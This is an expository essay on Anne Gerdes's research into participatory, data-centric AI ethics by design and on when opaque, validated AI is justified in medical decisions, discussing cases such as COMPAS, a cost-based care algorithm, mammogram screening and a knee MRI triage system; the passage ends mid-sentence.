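# Anne Gerdes on explainable AI, trust and participatory AI ethics by design

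## Anne Gerdes and the ideas her work builds on

Anne Gerdes is a Danish professor of information science who writes on the ethics of artificial intelligence, especially in healthcare. Throughout her work, she asks who should have a say in building a machine learning system, a program that derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. She also asks what could justify a doctor in relying on such a program when nobody can follow how it gets from a patient's data to its answer. Gerdes wants developers to involve domain experts (people who know the practice the system will serve, such as radiologists or social workers) and other stakeholders while the team is still working out its data. She accepts opaque systems in medicine if they have passed thorough tests and the doctor can also offer the patient a limited but useful explanation.

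### Career and writings

Gerdes has worked for more than twenty years on problems where philosophy, computer science and applied ethics meet, according to the University of Southern Denmark, where she teaches. She leads its Center for AI Ethics, which held its launch event on 8 December 2023. The university's *Center for AI Ethics* page lists steering committee members from computer science, the social sciences, the humanities and IT management.

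In October 2025 Independent Research Fund Denmark, a public funder, awarded Gerdes 3,694,554 kroner for the project Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Danish Healthcare. Its main case is breast cancer screening. Two specialists used to read every screening image in the Region of Southern Denmark, and the region planned to make AI a regular part of the reading from the end of 2025. According to Independent Research Fund Denmark's *How do we ensure that ethics and artificial intelligence go hand in hand*, a doctoral student will interview screened women about their concerns. The rest of the project deals with the responsibility and judgment of healthcare staff, and with tools that clinicians and developers can use together. Jessen (2025), in *New grant for research into the ethical use of AI in healthcare*, names two colleagues on the team: Benjamin Schnack Rasmussen, who leads clinical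 research at a centre for clinical AI, and the physician Frederik Duedahl.

Her main writings on these subjects, in order:

- 2018: *An Inclusive Ethical Design Perspective for a Flourishing Future* (2018). Gerdes argues that ethical design of the systems themselves is not enough, and that professionals and the general public also need moral habituation, the old Aristotelian idea that people acquire good judgment by practising it.
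- 2021: a conference paper on guidelines for dialogue in the design of explainable interfaces.
- 2022: *A participatory data-centric approach to AI Ethics by Design* (2022), her proposal for early involvement. The journal had put it online in December 2021.
- 2023: a systematic review, with Frandsen, of almost three decades of value sensitive design, a method described below.
- 2024: *The role of explainability in AI‑supported medical decision‑making* (2024), her case for validation combined with explanation.
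- 2025: *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* (2025), on patients' autonomy and physicians' judgment, and an article with Øhrstrøm on chatbots as possible guides to virtue ethics.
- 2026: a paper on chatbots as therapists and, with Fasterholdt and colleagues, a study of how valid and transferable MAS-AI is, a model for assessing the value of AI in medical imaging.

Gerdes has also worked on the ethics of robots, and the University of Southern Denmark lists a 2026 paper in which she and Walther argue against the feasibility of AI consciousness.

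### How people make a machine learning system, and where values enter

A project goes through roughly five stages. Someone frames the problem, people collect and label data, a computer fits a model to the data, the developers test the model, and an organisation puts it to use. In practice, projects often return to earlier stages. A program for reading mammograms, the breast X-rays used in screening, can serve as an example throughout.

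Framing means turning a goal such as "catch cancer earlier" into something a program can predict. The target might be a tumour confirmed by biopsy, a radiologist's judgement that the image looked suspicious, or a tumour that would have harmed the woman if untreated. Patients presumably care most about harmful tumours, which are the hardest to identify in a hospital archive. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, follow Barocas and Selbst in arguing that choosing a target is subjective and can systematically disadvantage some groups.

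Then the team gathers old images and labels each one "cancer" or "no cancer". If the archive holds few images of some group of women, the program has little data about them to learn from. If a radiologist labelled an image wrongly, the program learns from the error as if it were correct. The team also chooses which recorded facts to include. Some are only rough measures of what matters. Others, called proxies, correlate so closely with membership of a group that the program can treat the group differently even when the data doesn't name it. For example, a postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity.

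In training, the computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the errors on the labelled examples add up to as little as possible. But errors differ in kind. Suppose one image in 150 shows a cancer. A model that never raised an alarm would be right more than 99% of the time, and useless. So developers weight the errors, and the computer minimises something like

total penalty = *w* × (missed cancers) + (false alarms).

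Setting *w* = 20 means judging one missed cancer to be as bad as twenty needless recalls, and no dataset contains the right value of *w*.

Developers then test the model on cases they kept out of training, and they have to choose a measure of success. That choice was central to the dispute over COMPAS, which Simon and colleagues recount. US judges and parole officers used this program to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that it overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that the program predicted reoffending about equally accurately whatever the defendant's ethnicity. Both claims can be true. If a program makes 30 wrong predictions in each of two groups of 100 defendants, it is 70% accurate for both. But if 20 of those errors are false alarms in one group and only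 10 in the other, the first group has twice as many false alarms. Developers can't tell from the arithmetic alone which of these measures should define fairness.

A hospital that uses the program also has choices to make, such as whether to replace one of two radiologists with it or only have it advise both. In a 1996 taxonomy that Simon and colleagues still find useful, Friedman and Nissenbaum used the term emergent bias for bias that arises only in use, for instance because the actual users differ from the ones the designers had in mind. They distinguished it from preexisting bias, which comes from institutions and attitudes, and from technical bias, which comes from the limits of the tools or from forcing qualitative things into numbers.

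Dobbe and co-authors have criticized research on fairness in machine learning for concentrating on preexisting bias and neglecting other kinds. Their criticism is relevant to any data-centric approach, which deals first with how people choose, label and understand data and only then with the model. Careful work on data cannot by itself fix the measure of fairness, the program's role in the clinic, or *w*. There is still a reason to start with data, because framing and labelling come first and a team that gets them wrong may have to redo everything that follows.

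### Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations

Gerdes distinguishes "interpretable" from "explainable", though some researchers use them as synonyms. She calls a model interpretable to the extent that a person can inspect its structure, parameters and features and see how it reaches a result. Examples are a small decision tree, with rules such as "if over 70 and admitted twice this year, then high risk", and a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. Such models are also called "white box" or "glass box" models. A black-box model, such as a deep neural network, is too complex for anyone to follow in this way.

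Developers can still explain a black box's output from outside it with a post hoc explanation, for which they build a second, simpler model that approximates the output. The second model makes no predictions of its own, and it is always somewhat wrong, because if it matched the black box perfectly, the two would be the same model. Gerdes takes this point from Rudin, a critic of such explanations. Gerdes also mentions several forms that the explanations can take.

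Feature weights are the most numerical kind of explanation. Say a black box gives a patient an 80% risk of returning to hospital within a month. Using a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, an analyst makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs them through the black box, and fits a linear model to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The linear model's coefficients are the feature weights that explain the score. Three earlier admissions might raise it by 25 points, and living with a spouse might lower it by 5. These weights hold only for records similar to this patient's, so another patient's could be quite different.

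For an X-ray, the analyst can make a heat map by colouring each pixel according to how much it affected the output. A red patch over the lower left lung shows the doctor which area influenced the program's output of "pneumonia", but not which features of that area mattered.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. For example, the program would have put a patient in the low-risk group if their blood pressure had been 135 instead of 160. This is a fact about the program, and it doesn't follow that lowering the patient's blood pressure would make them safer.

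None of this would be needed if simple models always worked well enough, and Gerdes does not assume that they are inadequate. She thinks the link between complexity and accuracy is less straightforward than many people suppose. A simple model may perform very well on some data and not well enough on other data. When two models are equally accurate, she prefers the simpler one.

### Value sensitive design, participatory design and ethics by design

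In *A participatory data-centric approach to AI Ethics by Design*, Gerdes draws on three older bodies of work that differ considerably in what they require of developers.

Value sensitive design dates from the mid-1990s. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) define values as what matters to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics and morality. They ask designers to repeat three kinds of investigation so that each can correct the others. In conceptual investigations, designers work out which values are at stake, what those values mean, and whom the technology affects. In empirical investigations, they use interviews, surveys and observation to learn how those people see things and where their actions differ from what they say. In technical investigations, they examine how an existing system helps or hinders a value, or build a new one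 to support it.

In the mammogram case, designers might begin by asking what makes a choice to attend screening informed. They would then interview women about it and watch radiologists at work. On the technical side, they might change the software so that radiologists record their own reading before they see the software's.

Friedman and colleagues also distinguish direct stakeholders, who operate a system, from indirect ones, who rarely or never use it but are still affected by it. The radiologist is a direct stakeholder, and the screened woman is an indirect one. Designers are supposed to justify which groups they include and which they leave out, and to be open about their own values. Friedman and colleagues offer fourteen methods for this work in their survey, but no formula for resolving conflicts between values. They acknowledge that the right balance is not obvious, and their motto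 is "progress, not perfection". Gerdes and Frandsen later examined what became of the technical investigations.

Participatory design is older than value sensitive design and began in industrial relations. *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023), from the research organisation Data & Society, traces it to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where trade unions worked with researchers to shape conditions inside factories. Developers have to share the design work with the people who will use the system, often by trying out mock-ups and prototypes together before anyone fixes a way of working in code. They must let users make some of the decisions, which value sensitive design doesn't require, even of a designer who studies stakeholders with great care.

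Data & Society observes that user input rarely reaches an AI project before it is too late to substantially change the model or its data, and warns that participation can give people symbolic rather than real power. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites two works, one of them Gerdes's 2022 article, for the observation that most participatory efforts are brief or confined to a single phase.

Ethics by design is the most recent of the three ideas and the closest to a procedure. In 2019 the European Parliament declared that any AI model in use should have "ethics by design", and between 2019 and 2021 two EU-funded projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, developed it into a method. Gerdes cites the version that Brey and Dainow wrote for SIENNA in 2021. That version became the basis of guidance for projects seeking money from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which recommends the method but does not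 require it.

Brey and Dainow think that engineers generally lack the training to philosophise and do better with tasks identified in advance, so their full method sets out 63 of them. It starts from six values: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. Developers check the system's objectives against these values, turn the values into requirements, and assign the requirements to phases of their ordinary work, from setting objectives to final testing. For example, transparency requires that users know they are dealing with an AI. In the design phase, the team therefore plans a notice and looks for features that could pass for human, and in the testing phase it checks whether users understood. Developers should also presume that a dataset is biased or incomplete until they have tested it, just as programmers presume that new code contains bugs.

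Critics have objected that such a method fixes the values beforehand. Brey and Dainow reply that the six values are widely agreed on internationally, that a project may add others, and that an early assessment, preferably with an ethicist, should catch problems specific to the project. They also want outside stakeholders present when a team sets its objectives and again when it tests, which makes the method partly participatory. But an engineer can only use a list of tasks as a reminder to check the labels in a dataset. The engineer has to talk to clinicians to learn what a label meant to the one who entered it, and they may not understand each other. Gerdes told Independent Research Fund Denmark in 2025 that many tools for responsible development already existed. She said that clinicians and computer scientists have to use them together, and that "the challenge is to get common ground".

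## Bringing domain experts and stakeholders into machine learning development

In her 2021 conference paper on guidelines for dialogue, Gerdes looked for common ground between specialists and programmers. She drew on knowledge acquisition, a term from the era of expert systems, when programmers would interview a specialist until they could write down the specialist's reasoning as rules. Judging by the paper's title, she wanted more accurate algorithms as well as better explanations. In *A participatory data-centric approach to AI Ethics by Design*, she later argued that developers and domain experts should begin a project by reaching a common understanding of the data and of the practice that produced them.

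### Why the work begins with data

Gerdes is concerned that a program can learn an old injustice from past records and repeat it for many more people. Her sources for the article include Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, on software that profiles poor Americans, and Gillingham's work on models that predict child maltreatment. Eubanks complains, in a phrase Gerdes has quoted, that such a model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". This can happen because a family that gets counselling or drug treatment from public agencies has many entries in public databases, while a family that pays privately has almost none. A model trained on those databases will tend to rate the first family as riskier.

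In December 2022 Gerdes gave an example from outside computing. In Danish cases about removing children from their homes, Greenlandic parents living in Denmark failed psychological tests of parenting skills more often than Danish parents did. The tests asked parents to recognise facial expressions and interpret inkblots, and took Danish culture as the norm. If a developer later trained a model on such cases, the data would show only whether each parent had passed or failed. The developer would need someone who knew the practice to explain that some parents had failed because they were Greenlandic.

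The term "data-centric" comes from a wider debate in which Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, urged his colleagues in 2021 to concentrate less on models and more on data. Gerdes cites a report of his appeal. She also cites datasheets, in which the makers of a dataset record why and how they collected it, and model cards, in which developers state what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups. A developer can fill in either document without consulting anyone and still misunderstand a column in the data, so it matters that Gerdes also draws on Scandinavian work on cooperative design, and on Seidelin, Dittrich and Grönvall, who explored how participants could design data together.

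### A program that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known case of a badly chosen label in healthcare is a good test of Gerdes's approach, although she has not used it that way. Her 2022 article does not cite the case, and she mentioned it in 2025 only to warn about proxies.

In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a widely used American program that selected patients with complex needs for extra care. Its developers had no direct measure of need, so they used predicted healthcare costs instead. Sicker patients generally cost more, but as *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* explains, spending also depends on access to care, and unequal access probably accounts for the lower spending on Black patients. The program treated lower spending as a sign of better health. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected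 for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Two hypothetical patients both have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One sees her specialists regularly and costs her insurer $14,000 a year. The other lives far from the clinic, can't easily take time off work, and costs $8,000. A model that predicted costs perfectly would rank the first patient well above the second, though they are equally ill. More training would not help, because the model already predicts what it was trained to predict. A developer who ran the usual check for bias, comparing accuracy between groups, would also have missed the problem, because the real program predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients.

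Now suppose that, before training anything, the developers had told a nurse who arranges care for such patients that they planned to use next year's total cost as the target. She could object without knowing any statistics. If they asked her which of her sickest patients cost the least, she could describe people who miss appointments or never get a referral. The developers could then look for another target, such as the number of active chronic conditions. She might have doubts about that one too, since the record only includes diagnosed conditions, and patients who rarely see a doctor will have undiagnosed ones. The team would end up with a better label and a clearer idea of its remaining flaws.

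Would a real clinician have noticed? *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that the clinicians who used the program may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect years of too little treatment. The data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access would distort a label built on cost. So it is too simple to say that the developers lacked some knowledge that every doctor had. A doctor sees the patients who come in. A nurse who phones the ones who don't, or a patient who has stopped coming, may know more about this particular problem. (The finding also concerns one program at one academic medical centre, and other versions may have behaved differently.)

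A technical tool might have caught the mistake without any meeting. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a test of one such tool, AEquity, on the same problem. The researchers drew 1,024 patient records, 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. They labelled the records by active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs, and AEquity could pick out the label that produced the least bias. That is impressive for such a small sample, and it weakens any claim that only people can find a bad label. But AEquity is better for checking what the nurse said than for replacing her, because the researchers already had better labels for it to compare and knew each patient's race. It could not have made the comparison if nobody had thought of counting chronic conditions, or if the disadvantaged patients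 had been a group the data didn't identify, such as those without a car.

### Whether ethical design reaches the code

In 2023 Gerdes and Frandsen published a systematic review of almost three decades of value sensitive design, focusing on its technical investigations, the part of the method that puts values into practice in a working system. Value sensitive design is among the best-known approaches of its kind, and the World Health Organization has endorsed it, but Gerdes, summarizing the review in 2025, wrote that it has had a limited impact on the systems people build. Developers often find such frameworks too abstract and prefer purely technical methods to address bias and privacy. A review of published studies may miss companies that use the method without writing about it, but I know of no reason to think there are many.

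Gerdes's own proposal is of the same kind, so the finding counts against it to some extent. The best reply is that a decision about data takes far fewer steps to implement. If a workshop concludes that a program should respect human dignity, someone still has to work out what that means for the software, and the idea can easily get lost in the process. But a programmer can carry out a decision to target chronic conditions instead of costs by changing which column the model predicts, and every later step follows from that change.

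Few participatory AI projects, however, involve stakeholders in tasks like choosing models or features. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) cite a review of 80 projects in which only 10% did so. They then ran an experiment to see whether members of the public could make such decisions.

The task was to predict whether Americans with incomes under $30,000 had public health insurance. Simson and colleagues wrote up four decisions about the model in plain language. Participants chose which of nine racial and ethnic groups to keep in the training data, which allows 2⁹ − 1 = 511 combinations if at least one group has to stay. They chose whether the model could use race and sex (four options), how to process income (four options), and whether the model should be simple or complex (two options). Together that makes

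511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352 possible models.

Four more decisions, about how to test a model, gave 48 ways of evaluating each model and 784,896 results in all. The researchers trained every model and evaluated it in all 48 ways, so they could see exactly what resulted from the participants' choices.

The 517 participants were mostly visitors to a music website who had come to guess which songs an AI had made. For every decision, fewer than 10% said that they didn't understand the description, though many skipped the questions. The most popular choices were to keep all the groups, use all the features, pick the complex model and leave income as it was. The resulting model was close to the Pareto front, the set of models that can't become fairer without losing accuracy or more accurate without losing fairness. Participants also preferred to compare all racial groups with one another when testing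 for fairness. In 53 of 59 studies that used the COMPAS data, researchers had instead reduced the groups to two by dropping or merging the rest.

Ordinary people's preferences can therefore shape code without necessarily making it worse. But Simson and colleagues chose the questions and answer options in advance, and no agency was waiting to use the program. Participants voted separately and never talked to a developer, so the experiment did not test the conversation, which Gerdes considers most important. A participant who noticed that the target was wrong could have said so only by typing a suggestion into a box.

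### Who takes part

The same experiment suggests that participation does not guarantee fairness. About half the participants chose to keep every group in the training data, but the second most popular choice was to keep only people who identify as White. Participants were also somewhat more likely to include a group if they belonged to it, with odds about 2.4 times as high. A small or badly recruited panel could therefore have voted to exclude a minority from the data.

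Gerdes proposes involving domain experts and other stakeholders rather than holding a vote of this kind, and in 2025 she stressed clinical domain experts in particular. They can explain what a label meant to the person who entered it, which a patient usually can't. But experts may disagree with the people affected, and often have power over them. In the Greenlandic case, the domain experts would presumably have been the psychologists who gave the tests. A developer who consulted only them might well have been reassured. The developer would have needed a Greenlandic parent, or someone who knew Greenlandic families well, to explain what was wrong.

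Inviting the parent is not enough if developers can ignore what they say. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation calls a project participatory while the participants have little influence or even do unpaid work for it. They define participation more broadly than developers usually do. It includes the people who took the millions of photographs in ImageNet, a dataset behind much of modern image recognition, the low-paid online workers who labelled them, and web users, who improve models whenever they solve a puzzle to prove they are human. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation as work" and think the people who do it should be able to refuse, or get paid.

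Most of what Gerdes proposes would fall under what is called participation as consultation, where designers bring people in for a limited time. Consultation can fail in familiar ways. For example, some cities require workshops with residents before they approve a building project, but the planners may hold the workshop and then ignore what they heard. Participation as justice means a long partnership in which people can also seek redress or resist. One example is a tenants' association in Brooklyn that fought its landlord's plan for facial recognition and won. The tenants wanted the plan stopped, and a workshop on the quality of the landlord's data would not have achieved that.

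Sloane and colleagues also raise a financial problem. A software company profits by selling the same program in many places at little extra cost per customer. What a nurse says about one hospital's records may not be true of the next hospital's, so the company would have to pay for another consultation there. This seems to me the hardest practical objection to Gerdes's approach, because it applies even when everyone involved is sincere. A public health service that builds or adapts a program for its own region is in a better position, since it has fewer places to consult and bears the consequences itself.

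*Co-Producing AI* (2025) proposes a more demanding alternative, in which citizens, domain specialists and technologists decide together in all five phases of a project, from framing the problem to maintaining the finished system, and communities have a veto. Its researchers developed the idea in four three-hour workshops in Montréal. One participant said monthly meetings would last only if the budget paid for community members' childcare and travel, which suggests one reason brief consultations are so common. The evidence is thin, though. Of the twenty participants, nine were researchers, six worked in industry and five were civil-society advocates, so the call for community power came largely from professionals. The workshops produced a plan but did not test it on a real system.

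Gerdes can fairly answer that a modest meeting about data is better than an ambitious programme that nobody funds. I would still add the condition that when a label records one group's judgment of another, as with parents and psychologists, developers should hear from both groups before they use it.

### Whether ethical design serves the industry

In December 2022, a year after her participatory proposal appeared, Gerdes published a much more critical article about her own field. She argued that the technology industry had colonised AI ethics by funding research and influencing which questions researchers asked. She cited Abdalla and Abdalla, who saw a systemic conflict of interest in leading AI conferences' dependence on industry money but did not accuse individual researchers of dishonesty. She found the same conflict in Danish politics, where the finance minister had chosen the general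 manager of Microsoft Denmark and Iceland to head a government advisory board on digitalisation.

Gerdes also criticized ethicists, including herself, for turning to value-driven design to fix problems the industry had created. She argued that they had asked questions that suited a technical practice and had encouraged technological solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical fixes. In her view, value sensitive design works well with selected groups, but it seldom addresses anything beyond the project's own setting and lacks a general account of the power relations behind a project.

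One of Gerdes's examples raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to begin with data. IBM's facial recognition worked for White men but often failed for women with darker skin. The company responded with a more varied dataset, *Diversity in Faces*, but as Crawford had pointed out, it still sorted people into two genders and a set of races. A team can work carefully and with good intentions on a dataset without asking whether anyone should be classifying these people at all.

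Gerdes called instead for an emancipatory framework. She wanted researchers to side with the people whom AI harms most, ask who benefits and who bears the risk, try to influence public policy, and stop treating AI as inevitable. Her model was the early Scandinavian work with trade unions, in which researchers also tried to change laws and agreements. She noted Bødker and Kyng's view that participatory design itself had since lost its political character.

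Gerdes herself addresses the obvious objection that this is activism. Hansson had warned that researchers who campaign may damage their scholarship, and that they must never claim expertise they lack. Gerdes agrees about the limits of expertise, but replies that researchers are not the only experts and that people who live with a technology know things about it too. Her reply is good on expertise but less convincing on scholarship, because a researcher who has already chosen a side may find it harder to report that a program helped the people it was expected to harm.

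I don't think Gerdes took back her earlier proposal. In the December article she says that value-driven research had been relevant and had produced valuable insights, and that it was hard to see what else ethicists could have done. The political concerns weren't new to her, since her participatory article had already cited Eubanks as well as Bødker and Kyng's essay on the big issues. In 2025 she cited the participatory article in support of involving clinicians, and she welcomed the many available design frameworks but denied that they were a "panacea".

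Gerdes also did not join the two into one method. She ended the December article by saying that the ethicist can choose either to help particular stakeholders design particular systems or to act politically for people with little power. The later article is therefore best read as setting a limit to the earlier one. The American cost program is a fair example of that limit. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict active chronic conditions instead of total costs, the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. That is a large gain for sick people and hard to dismiss as solutionism, but a better label does not change the unequal access to care that made the costs misleading.

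Some researchers hope to deal with power within existing methods. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* looks for ways value sensitive design could take account of it, and Gerdes credits Friedman and others with a first step in that direction. It would help if designers at least wrote down who can overrule whom. But a hospital or company that invites people to discuss its data normally keeps the right to go ahead whatever they say. The community veto proposed in Montréal would take that right away, so I expect it will be much harder to find an organisation willing to try it.

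## What justifies using opaque AI in medicine

A hospital can choose its labels carefully, consult nurses and patients widely, and still end up with a deep neural network whose route from image to result nobody can follow. In her 2024 article on explainability, Gerdes asks what would justify a doctor in acting on the output of such a black box.

Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sorts the existing answers into two views. The Validation View holds that using a system is justified if it has passed the established tests of safety and reliability for drugs and devices. The Explanation View holds that the doctor must have a post hoc explanation of why the system produced its output. The views conflict only over a system that has passed its tests but lacks an explanation.

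### The case for proven performance

The philosopher Alex John London defended the Validation View in 2019 by comparing AI with the rest of medicine. Doctors have long prescribed some drugs without knowing how they worked, because trials had shown that the drugs were effective. London sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard, at least where medicine has no good causal account of the disease.

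Insisting on explanations can also hurt patients. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people tested for a disease have it. An opaque model catches 92 cases and an interpretable one catches 86. A hospital that chooses the interpretable model sends six more sick people home undiagnosed. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) compares this reasoning to Rawls's account of criminal trials, under which a procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough.

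Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations can mislead. A heat map shows only which area of an image mattered, so the doctor has to guess why, and will probably assume that the model responded to whatever she finds suspicious there. Babic and colleagues similarly argue that a post hoc rationale may not be the actual reason for the output, so the doctor may wrongly think she understands it.

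Ghassemi and her colleagues would therefore use explanations only to audit models, and justify clinical use by testing. They want far more evidence than a high score on the developers' own data. They ask for tests in as many different populations as possible, showing that patients do better and that marginalised groups don't suffer disproportionately.

### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also distrusts post hoc explanations, but she concludes that developers should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. If an explanatory model matches the black box's output for 90% of patients, it explains an output the black box never gave for the other 10%, and the doctor can't tell which patients those are. An interpretable model avoids this problem because the rules it uses to produce an output also explain it.

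Rudin thinks that many researchers have given up on interpretable models too early because they believe in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and that too few analysts know how to build such models. Buijsman cites four studies that give her some support, since they looked for the trade-off and found no clear inverse relation. An interpretable model might therefore not leave the six patients in the example above undiagnosed, but a hospital can only find out by having someone try to build a good one for the same task. That is reasonable to ask when the data are ages, diagnoses and blood tests, but it is much harder to do for mammograms, where the input is millions of pixels.

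Gerdes favours the simpler model when accuracy is equal, but doesn't say how much accuracy, if any, a hospital should give up for a model its staff can understand. Rudin and London have to disagree only when the simpler model is less accurate than the opaque one.

### The case for a right to contest

Ploug and Holm (Søren Holm, not the Sune Holm who named the two views) argue that patients, who can already contest medical decisions, should also be able to contest those in which AI played a part. To do so, patients need information in four domains. Below are examples of questions a woman might ask after a mammogram.

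| Domain | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Health data | Which of my records did the program use, and are they correct? |
| Bias | Has anyone tested it on women of my age and background? |
| Performance | How many cancers does it miss? |
| Role in the decision | Did a radiologist also look at my images? |

A hospital could answer all of these without explaining how the AI works internally. Ploug and Holm say the information has to be specific enough to use, so a notice saying only that the clinic uses AI is insufficient. But they also say the right can't extend to demands that would make it impossible to develop or use AI in healthcare.

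Gerdes finds the framework valuable but thinks it suits experts better than patients. Even a patient who knows data science may lack the medical knowledge to judge whether a clinical dataset is properly curated. Other patients would have to absorb all this on top of the news about their illness. Gerdes does mention some contrary evidence from Richardson and colleagues, who found in 15 focus groups with 87 people aged 18 to 91 that participants recognised how biased data could preserve bias in healthcare.

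Gerdes's objection is a good one against handing every patient a dossier, but it is weaker against the right itself. A patient could bring a second doctor or a patients' organisation to help, just as people bring a lawyer to court because few could conduct their own appeal. The helper would need exactly the information that Ploug and Holm list.

A different gap, which seems more serious, arises when a patient accepts all the facts but thinks the system weighed them wrongly. Buijsman sees no good alternative to explanation in that case, because the patient can't answer an argument that nobody can state.

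### Gerdes's combination

Gerdes argues from the side of the Explanation View, but she asks for a modest explanation and a great deal of testing.

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** Developers test the system on data that already exist. Elhakim and colleagues did this with the mammograms of an entire screening population, and concluded that AI could feasibly replace the first of two readers. Such a test puts no patient at risk. But nobody acts on the output, so it can't show how radiologists would respond to it, and good results on one dataset often fail to carry over to another hospital.
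2. **Prospective validation.** The hospital tests the system on new patients in the clinic that will use it, on the model of a randomized trial. Gerdes recommends pilot phases in which staff assess the outputs without immediately applying them.
3. **A post hoc explanation.** The physician gets an approximate account of the output, which needs only to be useful to this physician and this patient for the decision they face.

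Gerdes uses Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel's argument that an incomplete explanation can suffice. They argue that doctors' explanations of their own diagnoses are incomplete too, and that patients don't need a system explained in detail once someone has certified that it is accurate enough.

Gerdes notes that a physician answers for mistakes and an AI can't, which suggests that AI should meet a higher standard of explanation than a physician does. But nobody can fully explain a deep neural network, so the higher standard seems to lead back to relying on validated accuracy. She proposes that certification should establish that the system is reliable, and that an explanation need only help two people make a decision.

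### What an approximate explanation adds to consent

Gerdes uses a case from Bjerring and Busch to argue that testing isn't enough. An opaque but validated system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. Gerdes argues that without some explanation of the ranking, the physician can't responsibly discuss the recommendation and the patient can't give informed consent. Holm uses the same case but ties the need for an explanation to shared decision-making, in which physician and patient choose together based on the evidence and the patient's values. He allows that validation may sometimes be enough where the principles of shared decision-making don't apply.

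A post hoc explanation can help a surgeon check a system's output for an individual patient. If the feature weights give the most importance to an inherited BRCA1 mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, and to the mother's early cancer, the surgeon can check the record. She might discover that the laboratory had found the mutation in the patient's sister, not the patient. A trial wouldn't have caught this error, because it measures how well a system does across many patients.

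But the patient presumably wants to know how much longer she can expect to live, or how much less likely the cancer is to return, if the surgeon removes both breasts instead of one. The weights can't answer that because they describe the model. The surgeon has to find the answer in clinical research, and can then use it to justify the operation without mentioning the AI. If the surgeon finds no medical reason to operate, the weights don't provide one. An explanation therefore helps consent mainly by helping the doctor work out what to look for in that research.

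Feature weights also don't show which outcome the developers set the system to optimize. If the developers counted only survival without recurrence as success, the ranking doesn't account for whether the patient keeps her breast. That choice could matter more to her than any heat map, and the developers could tell her about it in a sentence.

An approximation can also make consent worse. If the weights are wrong for this patient, she may agree to irreversible surgery for a reason that played no part in the recommendation. She would have been better informed if the surgeon had admitted that nobody knew the reason. Holm replies that idealized models can still explain, just as the ideal gas law helps people understand how gases behave even though it is not completely true of any real gas. But physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, and Holm himself says the challenge for explanation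 methods is to reach the standard of validated scientific models.

Gerdes sets no test that explanations must pass, and her argument needs one. If almost any approximate explanation is acceptable, requiring explanations protects nobody, because developers can always generate one. A trial could test an explanation by comparing doctors who see it with doctors who see only the AI's output, and counting how many wrong recommendations each group catches.

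### The knee algorithm and the rule about stakes

Gerdes does not demand that medical AI be explainable in every case. For example, Bispebjerg and Frederiksberg University Hospital uses a black-box algorithm to sort patients referred by their general practitioners for a knee MRI scan. The algorithm analyses an image for signs of osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joint. If it finds none, the patient has the scan immediately. Otherwise, the patient goes to further consultations, because Danish guidelines don't approve an MRI scan for osteoarthritis.

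The algorithm decides, without human intervention, whether a patient gets a scan, and staff review its decisions afterwards. The radiologist may have to override it, since its developers didn't train it to recognise exceptions. For instance, a patient with a broken leg needs the scan even if he also has osteoarthritis. Gerdes thinks the radiologist needs a general understanding of how the developers trained and tested the algorithm, and needs to know that it follows the guidelines and is certified and monitored. A patient who asks why he got no scan needs to know much the same, except how the developers trained the algorithm, and neither of them needs a post hoc explanation.

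Gerdes draws on Zerilli and colleagues and on Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues to argue that the demand for explanation rises with the stakes. For low-stakes decisions, this means accepting the Validation View's claim that validation is enough. That doesn't undermine her position, because she only has to deny that validation is enough in every case.

The knee patient does get a reason, though. He has osteoarthritis, and the guidelines advise against a scan. Only the reading of the image is opaque, and a radiologist can check it by looking at the image. Nobody can check the recommendation to remove both breasts by looking at an image, and whether it is right depends partly on what the woman values. The two cases differ in these respects as well as in their stakes, so comparing them can't show that the stakes determine whether opaque AI is justified.

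London's argument also challenges the rule. A more accurate system saves the most people when the stakes are high, so a strict demand for explanation would keep opaque systems out of the settings where patients have the most to gain from them.

### Testing the doctor and the program together

Buijsman argues that even someone who cares only about outcomes should worry about opacity, because a person usually decides whether to follow the AI's advice. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem, overreliance, among 181 professional recruiters. Those with an AI that was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than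 those whose AI was 75% accurate.

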